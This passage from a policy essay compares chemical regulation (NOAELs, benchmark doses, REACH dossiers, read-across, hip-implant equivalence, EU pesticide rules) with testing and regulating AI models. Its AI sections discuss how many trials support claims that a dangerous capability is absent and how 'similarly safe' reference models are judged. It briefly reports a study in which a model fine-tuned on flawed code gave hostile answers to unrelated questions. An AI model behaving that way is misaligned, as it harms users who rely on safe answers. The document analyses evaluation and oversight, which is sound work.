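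The 2017 guidance recommended *model averaging*, in which the analyst fits several curves and gives the better-fitting ones more weight. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) kept model averaging but moved EFSA to Bayesian statistics, so that assessors can use existing knowledge, such as how common a condition usually is in untreated rats.

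The EPA prefers the benchmark dose too, but its 2012 guidance has analysts choose a single well-fitting curve. For measurements, the guidance defines the response by how much the control animals vary rather than as a percentage. The two agencies can therefore get different limits from the same data.

Brunken, Vieira Silva and Öberg (2025), in *Selection of the critical effect size alters hazard characterization*, reanalysed four studies behind official assessments of PFAS, using effect sizes of 5%, 10% and others, and both kinds of statistics. These choices changed the benchmark dose substantially, and larger effect sizes gave more stable answers. This sensitivity is a weakness, because a company that can pick the effect size and the curve after seeing the results can probably find a combination that suits it, and so can an agency that wants a strict limit. Fixed defaults help, but they are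 sometimes wrong for a particular organ.

Britain's Committee on Toxicity (COT), which advises the government on chemicals in food, is the most prominent sceptic of the benchmark dose. Its *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) recommended using the benchmark dose alongside the NOAEL for now. Members worried that assessors would treat the software as a "black box", and that they would choose studies because the curves fitted well and overlook messier but more informative ones. They also noted that toxicologists already know that a NOAEL is not a dose with no effect, and have built their methods around that.

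The point about messy studies is the strongest of these, because leaving them out could bias the result in either direction. The last point is weaker. A toxicologist who knows that NOAELs hide effects still doesn't know how large the hidden effect is in a given study, and the incentive to run small studies remains.

### Why NOAELs persist

More than 40 years after Crump's paper, the NOAEL is still the usual starting point for limits on pesticides in Europe. One reason is that the European regulation on pesticide data requires it, as Coja and colleagues point out.

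Another reason is that the old studies don't suit the benchmark dose method. Wignall and colleagues could not get a usable benchmark dose for 97 of their 352 chemicals. Ninety-nine of their 880 data sets had fewer than three groups, including the controls, which is too few to show the shape of a curve. Official test guidelines were developed around the NOAEL, so they favour a few large groups over many smaller ones. Dog studies use so few animals that the lower bound on the benchmark dose can fall far below any plausible value. A NOAEL is also quicker to get, because an assessor can read it off a table.

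These are good reasons to keep the NOAEL for old data, but they are much less persuasive for new studies, which companies could design with more doses without using more animals.

### A failed test of an AI model is a NOAEL

When testers try to get an AI model to do something dangerous and it doesn't, the result has the same form as a NOAEL, because they saw no effect at the highest level of effort they tried. The Singapore Consensus notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all warned in 2025 that they could not rule out some dangerous capabilities in their models. Those warnings are more careful than the phrase "no dangerous capabilities found", which doesn't indicate whether the testers made 20 attempts or 20,000.

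In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treated this as a statistical problem. A regulator or developer sets a threshold $p_0$, the highest success rate it would accept. Testers run $n$ independent trials and count $k$ successes. They may call the capability absent only if a model with a true success rate of $p_0$ would have produced $k$ or fewer successes with a probability no higher than the chosen error rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

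Suppose the threshold is 1%. By the rule of three, 50 trials with no successes are compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, so they don't support the claim that the rate is below 1%. Supporting that claim takes about 300 trials with no successes. If the model succeeds once, testers need 473 trials in all.

A developer that tests for ten capabilities needs more clean trials for each one, because every test could wrongly clear a dangerous model. If the model were exactly at the threshold for all ten and the tests were independent, the chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one would be 40%. The simplest remedy, a *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5% error by ten. Each capability then needs about 530 clean trials.

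This rule rewards thorough testing, as the benchmark dose does, because a safe model is more likely to pass when its developer runs more trials. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% is under the threshold, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a success. With 2,000 trials, the rule can allow up to 12 successes, and the same model passes about 79% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a way to reduce the number of trials. Testers check the evidence after each trial and stop once it is strong enough either way. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testers have to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because otherwise they could stop whenever the results looked good.

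### What plays the part of dose

The easiest candidate for dose is the number of attempts an attacker makes. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $d$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^d.$$

This is the curve from the preservative example, with $q=-\ln(1-p)$. So testers can calculate a benchmark dose for a model, meaning the number of attempts at which an attacker would have a 10% chance of success. If the model never succeeds in $n$ trials, the lower bound on that number is

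$$n\times\frac{\ln 0.9}{\ln 0.05}\approx\frac{n}{28}.$$

Fifty clean trials cover an attacker who makes fewer than two attempts. Three hundred cover about 10 attempts, and 3,000 cover about 105. How many trials are enough depends on the attack. Someone trying to grow a virus might manage only a few attempts in a year, but someone trying to break into a computer network could make thousands in a night and would know at once when one worked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

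This would be more useful for a developer to publish than "no dangerous capability found", because a reader could compare it with what attackers can do. It would also connect testing to safeguards. A developer can limit each user's attempts on a model it runs on its own servers, much as a regulator limits the amount of a preservative in bread, but nobody can limit attempts on a downloaded model.

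The comparison is weaker when the attacker is more capable than the testers and not only more persistent. Dose is a single number, but an attacker can also use better tools, train the model further or break the task into steps, and there is no agreed way to combine these into one measure. A rat's response to a chemical usually changes smoothly with the dose, whereas a new tool can take a model from failure to success in one jump. Toxicologists can also test doses far above what people will eat, but testers can't try a method that nobody has invented.

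Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current tests cannot set such a bound. They add that for misuse, testers need only consider what people could get out of the model. This narrows the problem, but a regulator would still have to guess how skilled those people are.

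An uncertainty factor is the obvious response to such a guess. A regulator could require testers to use ten times the effort it expects of attackers, or divide the number of attempts by ten. Either would quantify the margin that *Safety Cases* asks developers to show.

But a factor of ten may be too small, since better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one kind of software flaw about 14-fold. Toxicologists also partly guessed their factors, but they could later compare how rats and people responded to the same chemicals. AI developers could collect similar evidence by retesting old models with each new method and publishing how far the scores rose. After a few years, regulators would have some basis for choosing the factor.

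## Europe's "no data, no market" rule, from 2007

Like the United States, Europe long let companies keep selling old chemicals without testing them. New chemicals had to be tested, but about 100,000 substances on the European market before late 1981 generally did not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), usually called REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), ended that exemption. It came into force in June 2007 and gave companies up to 11 years to supply data on the old substances.

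REACH's best-known provision, Article 5, is the European Parliament and Council's *No data, no market* (2006). It bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have registered it, if REACH requires registration. To register, a company sends a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Polymers are exempt from registration, and separate laws cover medicines and food additives.

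Article 5 puts the burden of production on the company. But ECHA does not have to approve the substance, and it reads only some of the dossiers closely.

### Tests that depend on tonnage

The evidence a company must send depends on how many tonnes it makes or imports each year. Each higher tonnage tier adds requirements to those of the tiers below it.

| Tonnes a year | Main evidence added |
|---|---|
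| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, irritation, skin allergy, short-term poisoning, mutations in bacteria, short tests on water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, a first screen for harm to reproduction, mutations in mammalian cells, a short test on fish, a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study, a study of harm to unborn animals, long-term tests on aquatic life |
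| 1,000 or more | A fuller study of reproduction, a study of unborn animals in a second species, sometimes a cancer study |

A company can leave out the toxicity tests for an old chemical in the lowest tier unless there are signs that the substance is hazardous. This repeats the American problem on a smaller scale, since a chemical that nobody has tested may show no such signs.

Tonnage is an easily measured but rough substitute for exposure. A few tonnes of a chemical in a household spray may reach more people than thousands of tonnes inside sealed equipment. The tiers apply to each company's volume, so ten companies that each sell 90 tonnes of a solvent stay below the 100-tonne tier, although together they sell 900.

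From 100 tonnes upwards, a company can register with a plan for the more expensive animal studies instead of their results. It sends ECHA a proposal for each missing study, and outsiders have 45 days to point to existing results that would make a new animal test unnecessary. For old chemicals registered by the 2013 deadline, ECHA had until June 2016 to examine these proposals, so a company could sell a chemical for three years before ECHA told it to start the study.

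Companies that make the same substance must submit their data jointly, with one company as the lead. They must also share the results of tests on vertebrates so that nobody repeats them. By the end of 2017, ECHA held 67,005 registrations for 17,143 substances, or about four for each.

Companies had to register old chemicals in the top tonnage tier by late 2010, those above 100 tonnes by 31 May 2013, and the rest, down to one tonne, by 31 May 2018. Known carcinogens had to meet the 2010 deadline even at one tonne.

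### A complete dossier and a good one

ECHA checks, mostly with software, that every new dossier contains each required item. Since June 2016, its staff have also checked points that software can't judge, such as whether a company that skipped a test gave one of the reasons REACH allows. If ECHA doesn't object within three weeks, the company may start production. The lack of an objection also counted as permission for American drugs before 1962.

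ECHA rejects few dossiers. According to its *Evaluation under REACH* (2018), companies sent 15,558 new or updated dossiers in 2017, and staff looked at 4,752 of them. They asked for improvements to 1,211, nearly all of which passed on the second attempt. ECHA rejected 74, or 0.5% of all those sent. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 13,600 acceptances and 151 refusals for 2025, and some of the refusals were for unpaid fees.

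Suppose a company skips the 90-day study of a glue solvent, arguing that a similar solvent did not harm rats, which toxicologists call read-across. The completeness check can confirm that the dossier contains this argument, but can't establish whether the two solvents are similar enough for it to work.

In a *compliance check*, ECHA's scientists read the studies in a dossier and the reasons for leaving others out. REACH originally required ECHA to check only 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The EU raised the target to 20% in 2019, JD Supra reports.

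If the scientists find a gap, ECHA can order the company to fill it. The agency doesn't have to show that the substance may be dangerous, because REACH already requires the data. This gives it a large advantage over the EPA before 2016. But companies usually get two or three years to run the tests, and they can keep selling the substance in the meantime.

### How many dossiers have gaps?

By the end of 2017, ECHA had checked 1,350 of the 18,408 dossiers in the top tier and found gaps in 69% of those it checked. In the next tier, it had checked 430 of 11,342 and found gaps in 77%. ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2017) says that 168 of the 184 checks concluded in 2016, or 91%, led to a draft order for more data.

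ECHA mostly chose dossiers it already suspected, so these figures don't show that most dossiers were deficient. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 dossiers have gaps, and screening software flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 2,400 deficient dossiers and 700 sound ones, so 77% of the flagged dossiers would have gaps although the true rate is 30%. ECHA itself warned that the 2016 result showed how well it had selected dossiers, and that nobody should use that result to judge the rest.

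Germany's BfR and the German Environment Agency ran a much wider screening of 1,814 dossiers in the top tier and 2,053 in the 100 to 1,000 tonne tier. It covered eight topics, such as mutations, harm to unborn young and breakdown in the environment. In the top tier, BfR found that on average about a third of the entries on each topic met the requirements, a third lacked important data and a third were too complicated to assess within the project.

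*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) reports averages for the lower tier of 45% compliant, 24% non-compliant and 31% undecided. These final figures come from the 500 dossiers, out of 2,053, that the assessors examined in more detail.

The 24% is a share of entries, not of dossiers. Non-compliance ranged from 9% to 46% depending on the topic, so if the assessors covered the worst topic in every dossier, at least 46% of dossiers had a gap. If gaps on the eight topics were independent, the share would be about $1-0.76^8$, or 89%. They probably aren't, since a company that is careless on one topic is likely to be careless on others, so the true figure may well lie between 46% and 89%. The German results are therefore more compatible with ECHA's high rates than they look.

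Many of the gaps arose where companies argued for not doing the standard test. They did this for about 70% of the entries on average, according to BfR (2018), and often failed to justify it. REACH encourages companies to avoid animal tests where they can, so a missing study is not in itself a violation. BfR cautioned that its results didn't show that every questionable dossier was incomplete.

### What ECHA counts as checked

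The share of dossiers that ECHA has checked appears to have grown quickly. It was 4.6% at the end of 2017. By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked about 15,500 registrations covering 3,200 substances, or 23% of all registrations, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). The share was 34% among registrations above 100 tonnes.

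Part of the increase seems to come from a change in counting. The 2017 figure counts individual dossiers, while ECHA's 313 checks in 2024 covered almost 2,000 registrations and 272 substances. One check of a joint submission can count for every company that relies on the same data. Counting this way is a sensible measure of how much of the market ECHA has covered, but it doesn't mean that scientists have read 15,500 separate files.

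In 2024 ECHA finished following up orders for 241 substances, and companies had supplied the data in about 70% of cases. ECHA referred the other 30% to national authorities, which are responsible for enforcement. In 2016 and 2017 it had reported higher figures, 92% and 85%, but those were the shares of individual data gaps that companies had filled. A company that filled four gaps out of five would score 80% on that measure but could still fail on the later one.

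National enforcement can be slow. From 2012 to 2017, ECHA told national authorities about 207 cases in which a company had not done what it was ordered to do. At the end of 2017, 69 of these were still open, including one from 2012.

ECHA concluded 180 follow-ups in 2025, short of its target of 200, and blamed staff changes and computer problems.

### Where the authorities must make the case

REACH requires the most from companies at registration. Its other parts rely more on the authorities, and the burden of proof shifts as a substance moves through them.

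National authorities can evaluate a substance that worries them and request data beyond the standard list. They must first explain the concern, much as the EPA had to for its test rules. They evaluated 221 substances from 2012 to 2017 and wanted more data on 159. By the end of that period they had reached a conclusion on only 12 of the 159.

*Authorisation* is for "substances of very high concern", such as carcinogens and chemicals that build up in the body. The authorities must first show that a substance belongs on the candidate list, which has 253 entries, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*. The European Commission can then move it to a second list and set a date after which nobody may use it without permission. From then on, a company has the burden of persuasion and must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or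 that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

A company that applies in time can keep using the substance until the Commission decides, so it benefits from delays. ECHA received about 230 applications from 2021 to 2025, nearly 90% of them for compounds of hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen used in metal plating. After a court ruling, many users had to apply individually, and a backlog built up. In April 2025 ECHA proposed to restrict some of these compounds instead. This would give all users one set of rules, but ECHA has to justify them.

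A *restriction* bans a substance or limits its use. A national authority, or ECHA at the Commission's request, must show that the substance poses an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU. One ECHA committee then assesses the risk, another assesses the costs and benefits, and the Commission proposes a decision. The substance generally stays on sale during this process. ECHA received 14 restriction proposals from 2021 to 2025, and its committees completed 11 opinions. They delivered none in 2025, when they were working on the chromium proposal and a very broad one for PFAS.

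So Europe has not reversed the burden of persuasion for most chemicals. The authorities usually start with far more evidence than the EPA had, because companies have already registered the substance. But a gap in a company's dossier also weakens the authorities' case, so the company may benefit from having left it.

### Is "no data, no market" a success?

The rule's defenders can point to the amount of data it has produced. Within about ten years, REACH had brought in dossiers on some 17,000 substances, far more than TSCA's test rules had covered in almost 30. The companies that sell the chemicals paid for the data. From 2021 to 2025, ECHA issued another 1,198 orders for 6,693 pieces of information.

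Critics object that companies keep selling chemicals while gaps in the safety data remain. The Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* reports that, after the German screening, the European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, accused companies of breaking the law by selling hundreds of potentially dangerous chemicals. A missing study is not evidence of harm, and a ban might push users towards a substitute with an even worse dossier. But the rule promised to keep chemicals without data off the market, so the complaint is fair by that standard.

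Incentives are part of the problem. A company that leaves out an expensive study may never face a compliance check. If it's caught, the main consequence is having to run the study later than its competitors ran theirs, and it gets years to do so. Companies must also update their dossiers when they learn something new, but by the end of 2017 they had never updated about two-thirds of them. ECHA found that a letter warning that officials were about to examine a substance made companies about three times as likely to update its dossier, though it didn't know whether those updates improved the data.

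ECHA's *Five years on* (2026), a notice about its latest report on how REACH works, says dossiers have improved but many substances still await full evaluation. Certifico (2026) reports that late updates and poor data remain problems. Data on the toxicity of nanomaterials are especially scarce, and CIRS Group says most of the companies that register them have not met their obligations. HEJSupport, a campaign group, complains in its response, *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action*, that many planned restrictions are also late.

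The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH but missed its original target of publishing a proposal by the end of 2022. In July 2025 it proposed a separate regulation on ECHA's governance and funding, which would amend parts of REACH. The European Parliament's *European Chemicals Agency and amending regulations* (2026) records that the environment committee recommended its own version in April 2026. Better funding could help ECHA read more dossiers, but it would not by itself stop a company that ignores an order from selling the chemical.

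A simple remedy would be to let a registration lapse if the company misses the deadline for supplying data. ECHA would not have to prove danger, and the risk of losing its market would give the company a reason to do the study properly the first time.

### Training compute as a substitute for tonnage

An AI law could base its testing requirements on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers know this number and can report it, as chemical companies do with tonnage. EU law already has a compute threshold, but an AI law could follow REACH and use several tiers instead of one threshold. A small model might need only a few automated tests, a larger one testing by outside experts, and the largest an uplift trial.

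But tonnage is a guide to exposure, while compute is a guide to what a model can do, and so to its hazard. The number of people who use a model is a closer equivalent of tonnage. A regulator could use compute to decide which capability tests a developer must run, and the number of users to decide how closely the developer must watch for misuse. Even a developer with few users should have to test whether its model can help with weapons, since one user could be enough to cause harm.

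A compute threshold also goes out of date. A tonne of benzene is as toxic as it was in 2007, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that once took $10^{26}$ calculations would take 1/81 as many after four years, or about $1.2\times10^{24}$. A threshold set to cover the first version would miss the second. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or add a second trigger based on test scores, much as REACH made carcinogens meet the first deadline whatever their tonnage.

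### Reading AI safety reports

A regulator could easily check whether a developer's safety report is complete, with danger thresholds, test results, and descriptions of the elicitation and safeguards. A complete report could still be badly wrong. METR, for example, caught a mistake Anthropic made with a staff survey only because it examined the evidence behind the report. A rule that requires developers to publish a report, but makes nobody responsible for reading it critically, would amount to REACH with only the completeness check.

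ECHA received almost 14,000 dossiers in 2025, but an AI regulator would have far fewer reports on frontier models to read. Only a few companies train these models, and they release perhaps dozens a year, so a modest staff could read every report on the most capable ones before release. For smaller models, the regulator might have to choose which reports to read. It should pick some at random as well as those it suspects, because otherwise, like ECHA, it would struggle to say how many of the unread reports are sound.

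REACH's deadlines of two or three years would be much too long for AI models. If a developer had to finish a missing test within a few weeks or withdraw the model from its servers, it would have a good reason to finish the test. For a downloadable model, the regulator would have to read the report and resolve any gaps in it before release.

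## Judging a chemical by similar chemicals, from 2007

REACH requires companies to supply data on their chemicals, but Annex XI lets them use test results from a similar substance, a method called read-across. This saves money and reduces animal testing. It also lets a company meet its burden of production with an argument whose strength depends on how similar the two substances are.

### Filling a gap without a test

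Suppose a company's solvent needs a 90-day rat study, and nobody has run one. The company looks for a chemical with a similar structure that has already been studied this way, called the *source substance*. It then has to explain why the similar structure should lead to similar effects. It might argue that the body quickly turns both chemicals into the same compound, or that both act on the liver in the same way. Matching results from shorter studies of both chemicals would support this. If the argument holds, the company can use the source substance's 90-day result to predict the result for its own solvent.

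ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) sets out what the agency's scientists should check in each kind of argument, including impurities. ECHA warns that small changes in impurities may have strong effects, even when the law treats two versions of a chemical as the same substance.

A company can also group several similar chemicals and predict a chemical's effects from the pattern across the group. This is usually safer than relying on one similar chemical, because the company could pick the one with the most favorable result. Suppose five similar chemicals each harm one rat in five at some dose, and each has a study with 20 rats per group. Each study has a 63% chance of missing the harm, so the chance that at least one of the five misses it is $1-0.37^5$, or over 99%. All five would miss it only about 10% of the time.

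Computer models go further and use a formula to predict toxicity from a chemical's structure. Many simple industrial chemicals, for example, poison fish by dissolving in their cell membranes, so a model can predict the lethal dose fairly well from how much more readily a chemical dissolves in fat than in water. The model will badly underestimate the toxicity of a chemical that also reacts with proteins. REACH therefore requires a company to show that the model works for its kind of chemical.

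### Parabens and hexane

European authorities wanted to know whether isobutylparaben, a preservative, disrupts hormones, but they lacked a study of sperm quality in rats exposed to it around birth. Such data existed for butylparaben, which has the same atoms but a straight chain of four carbon atoms instead of a branched one. The authorities used the butylparaben results to help identify isobutylparaben as a hormone disruptor. The Nordic Council of Ministers (2025) examined this case and found that it followed OECD guidance on grouping chemicals. The two chemicals are extremely similar, and other evidence also indicated that isobutylparaben disrupts hormones.

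Hexane shows how the method can fail. This solvent, which has six carbon atoms in a row, has crippled workers who breathed it from glue. Pentane has five carbons and heptane has seven. *A comparative study on the neurotoxicity of n-pentane, n-hexane, and n-heptane in the rat* (Takeuchi et al., 1980) reports that when rats were exposed to each at the same concentration for 16 weeks, only hexane clearly damaged their nerves. The body turns hexane into a compound with two oxygen atoms spaced so that it can react with proteins in nerve fibres. Pentane can't form that compound, and heptane forms very little of the equivalent one.

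Someone who had data only on pentane and heptane would have wrongly predicted that hexane was safe for nerves. Read-across is normally most reliable when there are data on chemicals on both sides of the one being assessed, but here an assessor could not have identified the danger from the chemicals' structures alone and also needed to know how the body metabolizes them.

### How often ECHA accepts the argument

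ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023) covers 12,439 substances and counts each type of information for each substance as one case. Companies used read-across in 22.8% of cases and a standard test in 30.9%. The law required no information in another 28.8%, so companies used read-across in about a third of the cases where they had to provide information. CIRS's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* reports that read-across had risen slightly, to 24.4% of all cases, by July 2025.

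Companies rely on these substitutes for testing most for the chemicals they sell in the largest amounts. In the top tonnage tier, read-across, computer models, combined evidence and reasons for skipping a test made up 59.4% of cases, while tests made up 33%. This is partly because that tier requires the long and expensive animal studies that the law is meant to discourage.

ECHA says these substitutes "often fail to comply with the legal requirements", but it doesn't give an overall acceptance rate. In its published decisions on testing proposals up to August 2023, ECHA ruled on 304 read-across arguments and accepted 49%. It accepted arguments based on a group of chemicals more often than those based on a single chemical. The companies in these cases had approached ECHA with a plan for filling a gap, so their arguments may have been better or worse than those in dossiers ECHA hasn't read.

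The company has the burden of persuasion. ECHA can reject its argument without showing that the two substances differ, and the company must then provide the test. As with other data gaps, it can usually keep selling the chemical in the meantime.

### Software against the animals

In *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR) Outperforming Animal Test Reproducibility*, Luechtefeld and colleagues (2018) tried to automate read-across for thousands of chemicals at once. Their software measured how many structural features each pair of chemicals shared, then predicted nine hazards for each chemical from the chemicals most similar to it. A simple version scored 70 to 80% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hazardous chemicals and the share of harmless ones that it correctly identified. A version that used all the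 other data on the similar chemicals scored 80 to 95%. Repeated animal tests on the same chemical gave the same result 78 to 96% of the time, depending on the test.

In a 2019 reply, Alves and colleagues sharply criticised how the group had prepared its data and how little of the work outsiders could check.

The comparison is also doubtful. Suppose an animal test gives the right answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two runs then agree 82% of the time, because both are right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. Software that was right 87% of the time would seem to beat the animals' 82%, although a single animal test would be more accurate. A fair comparison would score the software and a single animal test against the same reference result. Even then, software trained on animal data can't show whether results in rats predict effects in people.

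The result was still impressive for simple hazards such as skin irritation. It is much less relevant to harm that builds up over months, which is the kind companies most want to avoid testing for.

### Plans to replace animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. The European Commission published its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* in June 2026. It has 22 actions and covers 15 areas of law, including industrial chemicals, pesticides and food additives. The Commission promises that by the end of 2029 it will make or propose the legal changes needed for the short-term steps, but it sets no date for ending animal tests altogether.

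The European Commission insists that new methods protect people as well as the old ones do. It accepts that this is hard to show for complex effects, such as harm to reproduction, because cell tests and computer models measure different things from animal studies. Somebody will have to decide how much protection the animal tests gave, which regulators have seldom measured.

The Commission also wants ECHA to try harder to accept animal tests only as a last resort. That is reasonable as long as ECHA can still reject a weak read-across argument. If rejections become politically awkward, the burden of persuasion could move to the agency even if the law stays the same.

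### BPA-free

Manufacturers can also rely on similarity without arguing for it. When shoppers began to avoid bisphenol A (BPA), many makers of plastics and till receipts switched to bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which do the same job because they have nearly the same structure. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed the available studies and found that both substitutes affected hormones, in most cases about as strongly as BPA.

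ECHA put bisphenol S on its candidate list of substances of very high concern in January 2023. By then, products containing it had been sold as "BPA-free" for years. The label was true, but customers took it to mean that the products were safer, and nobody had to show that they were.

In 2022 ECHA and national authorities assessed 148 bisphenols as a group and concluded that more than 30 needed restrictions. This makes it harder for companies to replace one bisphenol with another. A law could also require companies to run hormone tests on any chemical closely related to a known hormone disruptor before selling it. This would delay some harmless substitutes, but it would make the companies best placed to run the tests responsible for them.

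### Hips and their ancestors

American law on medical devices relies on similarity even more heavily. Since 1976, companies have been able to sell many devices without a clinical trial by showing the FDA that each is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. The older device may have qualified by comparison with an even older one, and the first in the chain may have been on sale before 1976, when no such review existed.

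DePuy's ASR XL hip, in which a metal ball moved against a metal cup, reached American patients by this route. The joint could shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 operations worldwide. In British records, around 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh and colleagues, 2013) traced the device's lineage through 95 other devices over more than five decades, including older metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed.

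Even if each comparison in a chain is reasonable, small increases in risk can add up to an unreasonable total. If every new device may be 5% riskier than the last, the twentieth can be about 2.5 times as risky as the first. With the hip implants, a company could also combine features from different earlier devices into a design nobody had tried in patients.

The route makes sense for a slightly altered syringe, and the FDA could not demand a trial for every such change. In 2016 it began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal hip implants.

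### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI law by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a form of read-across. A developer can skip some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

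The reference model must meet three conditions. It must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The developer must know enough about the model, which the code assumes if the developer built it. And there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

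The new model must itself meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on relevant up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must also have no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The developer bears the burden of persuasion, because it has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the whole comparison in its report.

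*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging". It gives the example of a developer that trains a large model and two smaller ones together. If the developer shows that the large model is safe and gives the smaller ones similar safeguards, the smaller ones may qualify too. This seems sensible, since smaller models can usually do less.

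The exemptions are more worrying. A developer whose model qualifies doesn't need to get it tested by independent evaluators, give outsiders free access to study it after release, or publish a summary of its safety report. Independent evaluators and outsiders are the people most likely to notice that two models are less similar than the developer thinks. If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the missing work, and by then a model may be nearly obsolete.

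The code doesn't state explicitly whether a model that qualified by comparison can be the reference for the next, which would allow a chain of comparisons like the one for hip implants. It refers to "exempted" parts of the full assessment, which suggests that such a model hasn't completed the assessment and so can't be a reference. The AI Office should rule this out explicitly, because the minor increases in ability allowed at each comparison would otherwise add up.

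### When two models are alike

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how developers make such comparisons, which it calls relative capability assessments. A developer can show that its model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards. Alternatively, it can show that its model is about as capable as one that safeguards made safe, if it will use similar safeguards. The Forum accepts modest improvements without deeper testing when a model is far from any danger threshold. It considers the method less reliable near a threshold, because a small rise in a score could mean real progress towards a dangerous ability.

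Benchmarks can also make different models look alike. If two models each get about half the answers right on separate samples of 200 questions, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 10 percentage points. A developer that counts any smaller gap as "no difference" benefits from using a short test, much as companies once benefited from small rat studies. The developer should have to show that the upper bound of the difference is small. Benchmarks don't help once both models score close to 100%, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that they can miss new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer.

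Models built in similar ways may not behave similarly either. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. This did not happen when the training data contained the same code but the requests said it was for a security class. As with hexane, a general comparison would not have shown the detail that mattered, and the two models would probably have scored about the same on a test of biology knowledge.

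Two AI models should therefore count as similar only if they have a similar design and get similar results on tests of the particular danger, with equally thorough elicitation. A developer that trains a model further should have to repeat those tests, including tests of the safeguards. Developers have tried to use automated measurements to confirm that a model has changed little since its last full test, but the Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that these techniques were "not yet reliable".

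Regulators can also use similarity as evidence of danger, as they did with isobutylparaben. The code by Samwald and colleagues already does this to a limited extent, listing a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" among the possible reasons for a developer to update its safety report. A developer that relies on its model's similarity to a safe one should also have to accept similarity as evidence of danger when a similar model causes harm.

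## Pesticides barred by hazard or judged by risk, from 2009

The EU and the US both require a company to prove that a pesticide is acceptable before selling it, but by different standards. EU law bars some pesticides because of their hazardous properties, mostly regardless of how much people would be exposed to them. US law lets the company argue that the risk is small or that the benefits justify it.

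### Disqualifying properties

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) requires the producer to demonstrate that a pesticide's *active substance*, the ingredient that kills the weed, insect or fungus, meets the EU's approval criteria. The producer sends a dossier to one member state, which checks within 45 days that it is complete and then normally has a year to write a draft assessment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the draft, and the Commission makes the decision. A new substance stays off the market until the Commission approves it.

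The member state first checks for most of the disqualifying properties. For damage to DNA, cancer and harm to reproduction, it uses the categories in the EU's chemical labelling law. Category 1A is for substances known to cause the harm, largely from evidence in people. Category 1B is for substances presumed to cause it, largely from animal studies, and category 2 is for those only suspected of causing it. Of these, only categories 1A and 1B disqualify a pesticide.

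If the substance fails, the draft assessment covers only that failure, so nobody has to estimate how much of it farm workers would breathe. The check for hormone disruption comes later but can also lead to refusal.

There are two main exceptions, and neither covers every property.

| Property | Exception for negligible exposure | Exception for serious danger to plants |
|---|---|---|
| Damages DNA (1A or 1B) | No | No |
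| Causes cancer (1A) | Yes | No |
| Causes cancer (1B) | Yes | Only if there is a threshold dose |
| Harms reproduction (1A) | Yes | No |
| Harms reproduction (1B) | Yes | Yes |
| Disrupts hormones in people or wildlife | Yes | Yes |
| Highly persistent and accumulating | No | No |

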